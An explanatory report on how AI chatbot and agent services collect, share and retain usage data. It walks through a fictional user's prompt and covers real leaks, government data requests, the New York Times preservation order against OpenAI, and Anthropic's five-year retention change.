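# Usage Data from AI Services as a Security and Privacy Liability

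## What an AI service records and who else receives it

Usage data is an AI company's record of how people use its products: what they type, when and from which device, and what the software does in response. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude add to it with every message. AI agents, which use the same models to carry out multi-step tasks, add to it as they open files, run commands and use websites. Some of the data is telemetry, which a product sends automatically to report how people use it and how it performs. The rest is conversations and account details. An AI company needs much of this data to run its service, but the records also describe people's health, money and work, and copies go to outside firms that users may know nothing about.

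### One prompt, from the browser to the model and back

Dana Whitlock and the chatbot she uses are invented, but real services create the kinds of record that appear in this example. Dana works in the payroll office of a hospital in Ohio and is on sick leave. One evening she uploads a letter from her doctor and asks the chatbot whether her employer can fire her before she returns.

The service has information about Dana before she types a prompt. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects a user's name, contact details, date of birth, login credentials, payment information and transaction history. Her browser sends its type and settings, the time of the request and her IP address (the number that identifies her internet connection). OpenAI uses the IP address to estimate the area she is in. The company also collects her device's name, operating system and identifiers.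 If she is on the free plan or Go, the cheaper paid plan, it keeps a history of the ads she has viewed or engaged with.

When Dana presses enter, her question and the letter become what the companies call content, which also includes images, recordings and material from any email account or other service she has connected. At the same time, the chatbot opens a new conversation and gives it an identifier, a web address that usually contains the identifier, and a conversation title. The title is a short summary that the service generates, usually from the user's first prompt. Dana's is "Fired during medical leave". These items, along with the chat's time, length and account, are its conversation metadata, which is data about a chat other than its text. Even without that text, Dana's title reveals both her illness and her fear of dismissal. The title and address are also usually in the web page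 itself, where code from other companies can read them.

Such records reveal more when they come from a chatbot than from most websites. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a news site's records show what a person is reading, whereas a chatbot's show what the person is seeking, often with personal context. Many chatbots also require people to sign in to use functions such as chat history and file uploads, which links the records to a name and an email address. An ordinary website might be able to link its records only to a browser.

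When Dana asks a question, the service combines it with its own standing instructions, the chat so far and whatever it has stored about her from earlier chats. It sends all of this to the servers that run the model, so whoever operates those servers handles it too.

The exchange also passes through safety classifiers, programs that score a text for how likely it is to break the service's rules. These scores are a separate record. Under the rules in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps the scores for a flagged chat longer than the chat itself, so a score can remain after Anthropic has deleted the text needed to check whether it was fair.

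The service also stores the answer Dana sees, along with some data she may never see. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists chat summaries, "personalized insights" and "model thinking steps" (the intermediate work a model does before it replies) among the data Google collects.

If Dana's first attempt to upload the letter failed, the app would send an error report, which typically contains the time, the software version and a stack trace (a list of the functions running when the fault occurred). Companies can keep these reports separate from conversations. When a business runs the Claude Desktop app on models hosted by Google, Amazon or Microsoft, the app sends conversation content only to the chosen host, but it sends crash reports and product analytics to Anthropic unless the business turns them off. This separation is a design choice, and companies have not always promised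 it. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, allowed the company to collect "any communications or content provided at the time the error occurred", and a clause like that could allow an error report to include Dana's medical letter.

When a user submits feedback, an AI service can collect more than the feedback itself. Google lets users stop it from saving chats to their activity history. If a user who has done this submits feedback, Google still collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files in them.

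Dana then asks the chatbot to find the hospital's leave policy in her email and draft a reply to the personnel office. The chatbot is now working as an agent, and the record becomes an agent trace, a step-by-step account of what the agent read, reasoned, ran and received. Dana's trace would contain the search of her mailbox, each message the agent opened (including colleagues' messages unrelated to her leave), the model's reasoning about them, and several drafts. When Gemini operates a remote browser for a user, Google's list of collected data also includes screen captures and cookies that hold website login information. Anyone who has such a cookie may be able to access the site as that user until the cookie expires.

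Agent records are also sent to other parties by design. In *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had added details about the data exchanged when Claude works with other companies' apps. According to ThePrint, Claude can send a user's inputs, its own outputs and instructions directly to a service the user has connected. Employers can collect agent records too. With the tools described in Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, an organisation can export data on usage, costs and tool activity from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to its own monitoring system. This data can include an event for each prompt a user submits.

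### Who receives the records, and what they need them for

The AI company's own databases hold the most complete set of records, but these databases are often stored on other companies' machines. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) contains 19 outside companies that process data for customers of its business products and its API, the interface through which other firms' software uses its models. Six of them, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, provide cloud infrastructure. Snowflake provides a data warehouse, a database for analysing records in bulk. A company that hosts a model ordinarily has to process the full text of a chat because the model needs that text to generate a reply.

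Analytics firms need much less. A list of events and a stable code for each user are usually enough to show how many people use a feature, where they give up and whether a new design does better. According to the August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code, for example, sent the analytics firm Statsig figures on speed, reliability and usage patterns, without any code or file paths. It sent errors to Sentry, an error-monitoring firm, and users could switch off either stream. Error monitoring requires the state of the software at the moment of failure, but Jazlan and colleagues consider a user's email address and IP address typically unnecessary for it.

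It is harder to limit what session replay tools collect. They record what a page displayed and what the user did, so that staff can later see, for instance, that people keep clicking on something that is not a button. A chatbot's page displays the conversation, so the recording can contain Dana's question and the answer unless the company has set the tool to mask them.

Support widgets, the small help boxes in the corner of a page, need to identify the customer so that a help desk agent can find the account. Advertising tags need an identifier that works across sites to recognise a person who saw an ad and record whether they later signed up or bought something. Both are usually third-party trackers, as are many analytics and replay tools. A third-party tracker is another company's code on a web page that reports visitors' activity to that company.

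Google's human reviewers need the text of chats to judge whether responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and to write better ones from which the models learn. Some reviewers work for outside firms, and Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them out. This de-identifies the account information (strips it of names, account numbers and similar labels) but not the text itself, so a doctor's letter pasted into a chat still has the patient's name at the top. Google warns users against entering confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. OpenAI makes more limited use of outside moderators for its business products, and may send them samples of content that its models have flagged.

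A recipient's legal relationship to the AI company determines what it may do with its copy of the data. A supplier is an outside company that handles data for an AI service. OpenAI says its service providers process personal data "based on our instructions" and only to perform their duties to OpenAI. European data protection law calls such a supplier a processor, and the company that decides why and how to use the data a controller. Business customers get some further control over which suppliers handle their data. In OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*, the customer authorises the suppliers on the published list, and OpenAI agrees to announce changes to it.

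Other recipients may use the data for their own purposes. OpenAI shares what it calls limited information with marketing partners "who are not service providers", to promote its products on other sites and measure the results. When a Gemini user connects an outside app, that app's owner handles the data under its own privacy policy. If a company received Dana's title on those terms, it could add the title to its profile of her, and the chatbot provider's promises would not govern what the company did with it.

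The difference between the two kinds of recipient is legal, and a user watching the traffic from her browser could not see it, because the same tag might send the same fields under either arrangement. Knowing the recipient's name is not enough either, since Microsoft, for example, hosts models for OpenAI and also runs an advertising business and a session replay product. Instructions limit what an honest supplier does with Dana's records, but someone can still break in and steal the supplier's copy.

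### The companies' reasons for collecting

The most obvious reason for a company to record usage data is to fix faults, which also requires the least personal information. Product decisions depend on patterns across many users, which a company can often study using aggregate data. For billing, the company needs to record each account and how much it used. These records are more detailed for agents, because their costs depend on how much work the model does.

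To find someone who is using a chatbot for fraud and shut the account, however, a company has to know both what that person wrote and who the person is. OpenAI monitors content for abuse and uses location to spot unusual logins. Privacy settings tend not to prevent this use of data. A Gemini user can stop Google from saving chats to the activity history and from using future chats to improve its models, but Google still uses those chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. Users have reason to want some of that protection, but it means that turning a setting off rarely eliminates the record.

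Companies have a reason to keep the conversations themselves for training, since real users' questions show where a model fails. OpenAI may train on consumers' content unless they opt out, and Anthropic does so if the user allows it. The companies differ most clearly on advertising. OpenAI personalises ads for its Free and Go users, depending on their settings, and can receive information from advertisers about what those users buy. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and would announce any change. Anthropic describes Claude as ad-free.

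### Disclosure, theft and compelled access

The same record can hurt Dana through unexpected disclosure, theft or legal compulsion, and a safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others.

Unexpected disclosure occurs when software working as configured lets a record reach a recipient the user did not have in mind, with no intruder involved. The recipient might be an advertising company that receives the title of a conversation, or it might be the user's employer. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can read the content of its members' chats, and if Dana had opened a personal account with her hospital email address, OpenAI could tell the hospital that the account exists. The AI company controls most of the remedies, which include sending less data, masking more of it and telling people who receives what.

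Contracts and privacy policies do not bind a thief, so the harm from a theft depends on what the stolen copy contained. Each additional supplier with a copy is another place to steal it from. Dana's email address and conversation title would be enough to write a convincing fake message from the hospital's personnel office. Her agent trace could do more harm if it contained a working login.

Compelled access occurs when a court or the police require the company to hand over records. US practice treats content differently from other data. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), US authorities can obtain non-content data with a subpoena, a formal demand that often needs no judge's approval, but they need a warrant or its equivalent for content. Microsoft applies the same rule. OpenAI can also disclose data without legal process in an emergency involving a risk of death or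 serious injury. On a valid request, it will preserve a user's data for 90 days, which can be extended by another 90, while investigators obtain the legal documents they need.

OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists names, email addresses, payment information and transaction history as examples of non-content data, and defines content as text or files that go into or come out of the service. OpenAI does not mention conversation titles in either category. A title is text that the service generates from a prompt, which is a good argument for treating it as content. That classification would decide whether police needed a warrant to learn what Dana had asked about.

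Government requests for user data are few relative to the number of users, but they are rising fast. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 non-content requests and disclosed data in response to 146 of them. It also received 75 content requests and disclosed data in response to 62. In the first half of 2026, it received 620 non-content requests and 146 content requests, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic received 20 non-content requests and 2 content requests in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's 2025 totals exclude national security demands, which US law lets companies publish only in broad ranges.

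Private opponents can also seek a user's chats through the courts. In its guidance for parties to civil cases, OpenAI (2026) says it will answer valid requests as far as the law permits and notify users before disclosure where it legally can. If the hospital fired Dana and she sued, its lawyers could try making such a request, or ask the court to make her produce the chats herself.

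## 2023 to 2026: chat records exposed by the companies' own errors

AI companies and app makers have repeatedly exposed chat records to strangers through their own errors, including a faulty cache, databases with no password and share links that search engines could find. Reports of these errors usually count the records that an outsider could have opened. That count can be far larger than the number of records anyone did open or copy, which is often unknown.

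### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

On Monday 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw other people's conversation titles instead of their own in their chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the problem to how it fetched user data. In its report on the outage, OpenAI said it kept copies of user information in a cache, a temporary store, so that its servers did not have to query the main database for every request. The servers reached the cache through redis-py, a free software library, using a pool of shared connections. After a connection had served one user's request, it could be reused for another user's.

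Each connection had a queue for requests and a queue for replies, and the server matched replies to requests by their order. Suppose Dana's browser asked for her list of chats, and the server cancelled the request after it had entered the request queue but before collecting the reply. The reply, including the title "Fired during medical leave", would stay on the connection. If a stranger's request came next, the server would treat Dana's reply as the answer to it. In most cases the leftover data was of the wrong type and the stranger got an error message. But if the stranger had also asked for a list of chats, the data would look valid, and Dana's titles would appear on the stranger's screen.

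At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a change to its server that accidentally caused a surge in cancelled requests. Every connection then had a small chance of returning the wrong data.

The same fault affected payment details. For nine hours, a subscriber to the paid ChatGPT Plus plan who opened their subscription management page might have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Some confirmation emails containing the card type and last four digits also went to the wrong people. OpenAI estimated that the fault may have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active in those nine hours. It did not say how many people this was, and it could not rule out a few earlier cases.

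The 1.2% covers users whose details could have been seen. To see them, another person had to open a misdirected email or visit the subscription page at the wrong moment, and OpenAI believed that the number of users whose data was actually revealed was "extremely low". The evidence that people saw the titles is firmer, because users posted screenshots of them on Reddit, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*. OpenAI did not say how many people's titles appeared, but it said the first message of a new conversation might also have been visible. Viewers got whatever reply was left on a connection, so the bug would have been little use for looking up a particular person.

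OpenAI helped fix the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. The check is more useful than the fix because it should catch this kind of mix-up whichever software causes it.

### Samsung's ban, OpenAI's history switch and the Italian order

That spring Samsung barred staff from using generative AI tools on company devices and networks after discovering that employees had pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. It worried that the code was now on outside servers, where it would be hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might eventually see it. No public evidence has emerged that anyone did.

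In April 2023 OpenAI let users turn off chat history. New chats then stayed out of the sidebar and out of model training, although OpenAI kept them for 30 days to check for abuse. Because these chats had no titles in the sidebar, a caching fault could not show their titles there to other users. The setting did not protect payment details or stop employees from sending code to OpenAI.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, intervened more forcefully. It opened an inquiry after press reports of the March fault, according to its eventual decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. On 11 April the Garante listed nine measures that OpenAI would have to take, including explaining how it trained models on personal data, letting people object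 to that use, asking users their age and running a public information campaign. ChatGPT returned at the end of the month. OpenAI's commitments included a more visible privacy policy and a new opt-out form for EU citizens, according to *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

None of the nine measures dealt with the cache. The fault had drawn the regulator's attention, but the inquiry was mostly about training data and children.

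The fine that followed in November 2024 had the same emphasis. Of the €15 million total, €9 million was for OpenAI's failure to show that it had identified a legal basis for training, its inadequate privacy information and its lack of age checks. Another €5.68 million was for not carrying out the information campaign as ordered. Only €320,000, about 2%, related to the March fault, and it was for not notifying the Garante. OpenAI had told the Irish regulator within the 72-hour legal limit and assumed that Ireland would inform the others. But OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so the Garante considered itself entitled to a separate notification. The Garante rated the violation as low in severity, partly because the fault had potentially affected only 440 Italian users and OpenAI had fixed it quickly.

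OpenAI no longer has to pay the fine. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost the power to make it. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a company that handles people's data across several member states answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had begun formal proceedings and almost nine months before the fine.

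The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The court disagreed, relying on an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. The court held that a case moves to the new lead regulator at any time before a final decision. It therefore did not consider whether OpenAI should have notified the Garante, or any of the other alleged violations.

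*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, argues that the court never explained in its ruling how Ireland could gain power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If Ireland has no such power and Italy is not allowed to act, no regulator can. The commentary applies the same reasoning to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and faces about a dozen separate European investigations. DeepSeek might be able to end them all by opening an office in one member state shortly before the first fine.

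### DeepSeek's open log database

In January 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password, a far more basic error than OpenAI's. Wiz had examined DeepSeek's internet-facing systems while the company's R1 model was attracting worldwide attention. It listed about 30 DeepSeek web addresses, most of which led to ordinary things such as the chatbot, a status page and documentation. It then looked for open ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections, beyond the two that websites normally use. It found two more, and they led to the database.

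The whole search took minutes. The database ran on ClickHouse, software that many companies use to store and analyse logs, which has a built-in web page where visitors can type commands. Wiz used it to list the tables. One table, log_stream, contained more than a million entries, the earliest from 6 January 2025. Its columns held the time of each event, the internal service involved, chat history in plain text, API keys and details of how DeepSeek had organised its servers. An API key works like a password for software, so anyone who copies a valid one may be able to send requests as its owner.

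Engineers keep operational logs to find out why a request failed or ran slowly, and the easiest way to do that is to save the request as it arrived. A request to a chatbot contains the conversation. If it comes from another company's software, it also contains a key that proves who is sending it, so saving the whole request copies both into the log. Wiz did not establish how DeepSeek's logging worked, but the table fits this explanation. One column referred to the internal interfaces handling the requests, and another held the accompanying text.

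Engineers could answer many of the same questions with a log that recorded only each request's identifier, length, duration and result. Logging the chat itself also creates a copy that can survive after the user deletes the original, unless the company has arranged to delete both.

Wiz had full control over the database, so an intruder could have done more than read the table. Depending on the settings, an intruder might also have been able to read files from the server. Wiz says it did not go beyond exploring what was there, and DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz contacted it. Whether anyone else had got in first is unknown. The date of the oldest entry does not show how long the database had been open, and if Wiz could find it within minutes, other people scanning the internet could have done so too.

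Vyro AI, the company behind the image generator ImagineArt, also left several days of logs on an unprotected server. The logs contained authentication tokens, which keep a user signed in. According to Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, an attacker with the tokens could have taken over accounts and opened their chat histories, including chats that were not in the logs. Search engines may have indexed the server months before researchers reported it, which would have made it easier to find.

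### Shared chats in search results

In other cases users made the chats public themselves, often without realising how public. ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all let a user turn a conversation into a web page and send someone the link. The page typically needs no password, since the recipient may not have an account. Its address is too long to guess, so in practice only people with the link can find it until a search engine indexes the page. Strangers can then find it by searching for a name or phrase from the chat.

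ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google results in the summer of 2025. Users had created a link to a chat and ticked a box to make it discoverable, and smaller text below the box explained that the chat could appear in web searches. They had formally agreed to this, but some of the chats were so personal that it is hard to believe the users had understood the box. OpenAI removed the feature, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it had given people too many chances to share things by accident.

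Grok's users had not agreed even in that sense, because xAI had not warned them that pressing the share button created a page that search engines could list. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported in August that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including medical and psychological questions. Anyone a user had described in these chats, such as a relative or colleague, had not agreed to anything.

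Anyone could find all of these pages with a search engine. Reporters read some of them, but there is no reliable count of other readers. A company can disable the links and ask search engines to drop the pages, but neither step removes copies people have already saved.

A company can prevent the problem by adding an instruction to each shared page that tells search engines not to index it. Companies had good reason to do so by 2025, because Google's search engine had indexed shared chats from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, in September 2023. But in July 2026, *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* (Cox, 2026) reported that Google results contained many Claude chats, along with apps and documents people had made with Claude. They included meeting notes, a therapy app and a dashboard that seemed to be for analysing medical bills. Cox wrote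 that their creators may not have realised that strangers could see them.

### The same faults in 2026

The largest of these exposures, by number of messages, came from Chat & Ask AI, an app by Codeway that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Such an app keeps its own copy of each conversation, which the model companies' security does not protect.

Codeway stored its copies in Firebase, a Google service for running apps, and misconfigured it. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, Firebase by default makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and in this app that status was enough to open the stored data. Codeway had not added a check that each record belonged to the person requesting it, the kind OpenAI added after March 2023. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million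 messages* (2026) calls the error well known and well documented, and says it also exposed data from users of Codeway's other apps.

An independent researcher known as Harry found that he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. The files contained complete chat histories with timestamps, the name each user had given the chatbot, and the model they had chosen. Some users had asked about suicide or how to make drugs.

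Someone certainly took data in this case, because Harry extracted a sample of about a million messages from 60,000 users to analyse. That is a small fraction of what he could reach, but still a lot of private conversations for one well-meaning stranger to hold. Harry alerted Codeway on 20 January 2026, and the company fixed the error across its apps within hours, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. The database may have been open for a long time before that, and it is not known whether anyone else copied it. Harry then built a tool to look for the same weakness elsewhere and found it in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested. Those apps may not be typical, but the result suggests that Codeway was not unusually careless.

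A similar case followed nine months later at 302.ai, which also sells access to other companies' models. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of its files, totaling 22.72 terabytes, that anyone could open. The files were in a storage bucket on Microsoft's Azure cloud, an online folder for large numbers of files whose owner decides whether the public can read it. Cybernews thought 302.ai had probably exposed the files by accident but could not be sure.

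Images, video and audio took up nearly all the space, but the most revealing files were the chat logs, which Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) puts at more than 144,000. Each log recorded a user's prompts, the model's answers, the time, the model used and the cost. Some contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which the users had probably typed in themselves. Another 26,000 or so compressed files held conversation summaries and documents users had attached.

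Several logs came from the customer support chatbot of a well-known sex doll maker. Its customers had contacted a shop and may never have heard of 302.ai. They could not have protected themselves by choosing a more careful AI company or changing a privacy setting.

In August 2024, Cybernews found an open storage bucket containing 346,381 files at WotNot, an Indian company that helps businesses build chatbots (Cluley, 2024, *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records*).

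302.ai took its files offline after Cybernews contacted it. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had opened or downloaded the files, but outside researchers usually cannot see who has visited a storage bucket. 302.ai could check if it had kept a record of visits. In the thefts from AI suppliers that same autumn, intruders did take records.

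## 2025: court orders and policies that lengthened retention

An AI company can limit the damage from its own errors, such as showing one user's chats to another or leaving a database publicly accessible, by deleting old records. In 2025, two large companies began keeping more records. A US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted. Anthropic lengthened its retention period (how long it keeps a record before deleting it) to five years for consumers who let it train models on their chats.

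### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers accuse OpenAI of copying millions of articles to train its models, and say that ChatGPT repeats parts of those articles to users, which the lawyers call regurgitation. The second accusation made chat logs valuable evidence, because they record ChatGPT's responses.

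OpenAI was erasing some of those logs within 30 days of a user deleting a chat or closing a Temporary Chat (which ChatGPT does not keep in the user's history). In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to make OpenAI keep everything. Wang refused, but she asked whether OpenAI could set the deleted chats aside or anonymise them. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws.

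The publishers tried again on 12 May with a letter about the volume of chats that OpenAI was deleting. Wang ruled the next day, before OpenAI had replied. Her *Order* (2025) required the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and the API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero data retention, a contractual promise not to store prompts and responses after answering a request. If, in June 2025, Dana had deleted her chat about medical leave, it would have disappeared from her history, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in a separate store. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security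 team could open that store.

The publishers wanted the deleted chats because they suspected these differed from the chats users kept. Someone who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might delete the chat to hide what they had done. If many people did this, a sample of the remaining chats would make regurgitation look rarer than it was.

In its objection, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had no evidence that anyone deleted chats for this reason, or that ordinary users could get articles out of ChatGPT. It already kept tens of billions of chats, which it considered more than enough for a representative sample. It said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved had nothing to do with their claims. OpenAI also argued that API customers cannot select individual records to delete, so none of them could have used deletion to hide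 what they had done. That argument is hard to rebut, but Wang kept the API under the order.

Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Wang had told the two sides to arrange a comparison of deleted and retained chats, which could test that inference, and OpenAI searched its recent logs for it. The publishers describe the exercise in a later filing (News Plaintiffs, 2026), but the result is redacted in the public copy, so the public cannot tell whether the main reason for the order was sound.

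The people whose chats were affected had little say in the case. One outsider asked to join it to object to the publishers' "overreaching into the private affairs of third parties", but the court refused on procedural grounds. This left OpenAI to argue for its users' privacy while it also had an interest in keeping evidence from its opponents.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, sets out the terms the two sides agreed. OpenAI must still hold what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The agreement gives no date for deleting the rest. OpenAI must also keep saving the logs of accounts connected to almost 90 web domains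 that the publishers named, wherever the users are. Most of the domains look like small news sites, so the publishers presumably suspect the sites' owners of using ChatGPT to rewrite other people's articles.

OpenAI describes the stored material as user data from April to September 2025. Although the order came in May, OpenAI would still have had some chats that users deleted in the second half of April, because the 30-day deletion period had not ended.

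### Twenty million chats as evidence

The publishers also needed chats for their experts to examine, and the ones they received came from a different period. They had asked for 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the technical burden and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excluded deleted chats, temporary chats and those from ChatGPT Enterprise, so it contained only chats that people had left in their history.

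OpenAI then declined to hand over the full sample and offered instead to search for conversations involving the publishers and produce only those. That would have exposed far fewer people, but a search for newspapers' names could miss an article that ChatGPT had repeated without naming the source. The publishers would also have had to trust their opponent to run the search.

Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to produce all 20 million de-identified chats. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, News Plaintiffs (2025) called its concern for privacy "simply a pretext". Wang refused, writing that OpenAI would not have spent time and money de-identifying the whole sample if it had never intended to produce it. According to the National Law Review, she accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but thought three safeguards dealt with them: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to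 20 million, the de-identification, and a court order restricting what the parties could do with the material.

OpenAI appealed to Stein. In an updated objection in December, OpenAI (2025) said that the disclosure was too large to meet the rule that demands for evidence must be proportionate to the needs of the case. Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under that standard, a district judge can uphold an order that he might not have made himself.

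By then OpenAI had produced a first version, on 15 December, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand per chat and called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. The episode shows how hard it is to de-identify conversations in bulk without leaving details that may reveal who wrote a chat or removing so much that experts have nothing left to analyse.

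In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That is more than four times the size of the first sample.

In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for its handling of the logs. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They say it had to replace more than a million of the chats chosen for the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what OpenAI called a processing error. They also say that OpenAI already held 78 million de-identified conversations in searchable form when one of its engineers told the court that it would need to design a custom system to search its logs for particular text.

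If the first allegation is true, the order failed to preserve some of the evidence it was meant to protect. OpenAI had told the court in June 2025 that it was preserving prompts and responses from its consumer products and the API. In August 2026, it responded to the motion by saying that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Much of the testimony that would settle the matter is blacked out in the public filing.

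By the autumn, OpenAI was using the sample it had fought to withhold as a defence. Its expert found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers had fought to get the sample but now wanted the court to stop OpenAI from relying on it. They argue that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question, and that such chats are an important source of copied text.

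The court has not yet decided whether training on the articles was fair use, an exception to US copyright law. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the news publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. With so much money at stake, appeals seem likely, and the dispute over the logs could last as long as the case.

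### Anthropic's five-year period

Anthropic lengthened its retention by choice, whereas OpenAI did so under a court order. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* had earlier made 30 days Anthropic's default retention period. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep chats for five years if users allowed it to train models on them, and for 30 days otherwise.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applies the change to people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, including when they use Claude Code. Claude Code's records can contain a person's programming work as well as their questions. Business, government, education and API customers keep their separate terms. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to choose, and could not continue using Claude after that until they did.

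The longer period covers only new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Inactive chats kept their old terms, but asking one more question in an old chat could bring it under the new ones. Anthropic also keeps feedback on Claude's answers for five years.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. It said users' chats would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would help the company detect scams and other abuse more accurately, with fewer false alarms about harmless conversations. It also said that it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data and does not sell users' data.

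Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic used to train on a user's chats only if the user had switched the setting on, but under the new terms it may do so unless the user switches it off. Both descriptions are fair, because users do get a choice, but those who pay little attention to it are more likely to end up with the five-year retention period. Wheeler also notes that Anthropic may still process some content from people who opt out.

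### What remains after a user deletes a chat

The table lists the two companies' published retention periods. OpenAI's come from its June 2025 page, which it updated that October, and Anthropic's come mainly from its August 2025 announcement.

| Type of record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | Kept until the user deletes them | Five years if the user allows training; otherwise a 30-day period |
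| Chats the user deletes | Removed from the account at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Not used for future training |
| Business and developer access | API logs: 30 days, or none with zero data retention. Enterprise and Edu: administrators set the period | The five-year period does not apply |
| Records that may last longer | Anything OpenAI must keep for legal or security reasons | Feedback: five years. Safety scores: longer than the flagged chat |

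For an ordinary ChatGPT user, the 30 days begin only when they delete something. Undeleted chats can stay for years, so someone who never clears their history may have a longer record at OpenAI than a Claude user who agreed to the five-year period.

OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company keeps even material marked for deletion for 30 days "so that we can go back". This helps engineers undo mistakes and investigators look into attacks, but an intruder who gets in during that time could also find the deleted chats.

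Other copies of a chat can last longer. If a company has copied the chat into a de-identified research collection and removed the account number, it may be unable to find that copy when the user asks for deletion. The 78 million conversations in the publishers' motion were copies of this kind, though News Plaintiffs do not say whether they would have been deleted when a user deleted the original chats. If the user attached the chat to feedback, the feedback has its own retention period. Anthropic's promise about deleted chats concerns future training, so deleting a chat does not change a model that has already been trained on it. A supplier or connected app with its own copy may delete it later than the AI company does, or never.

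Zero data retention avoids most of this by not creating a stored copy. Under OpenAI's version, the company does not log a business customer's prompts and responses or keep them to continue a conversation later. The court order of May 2025 did not affect these customers, because it required OpenAI to keep data it would otherwise delete, and OpenAI had no such data from them.

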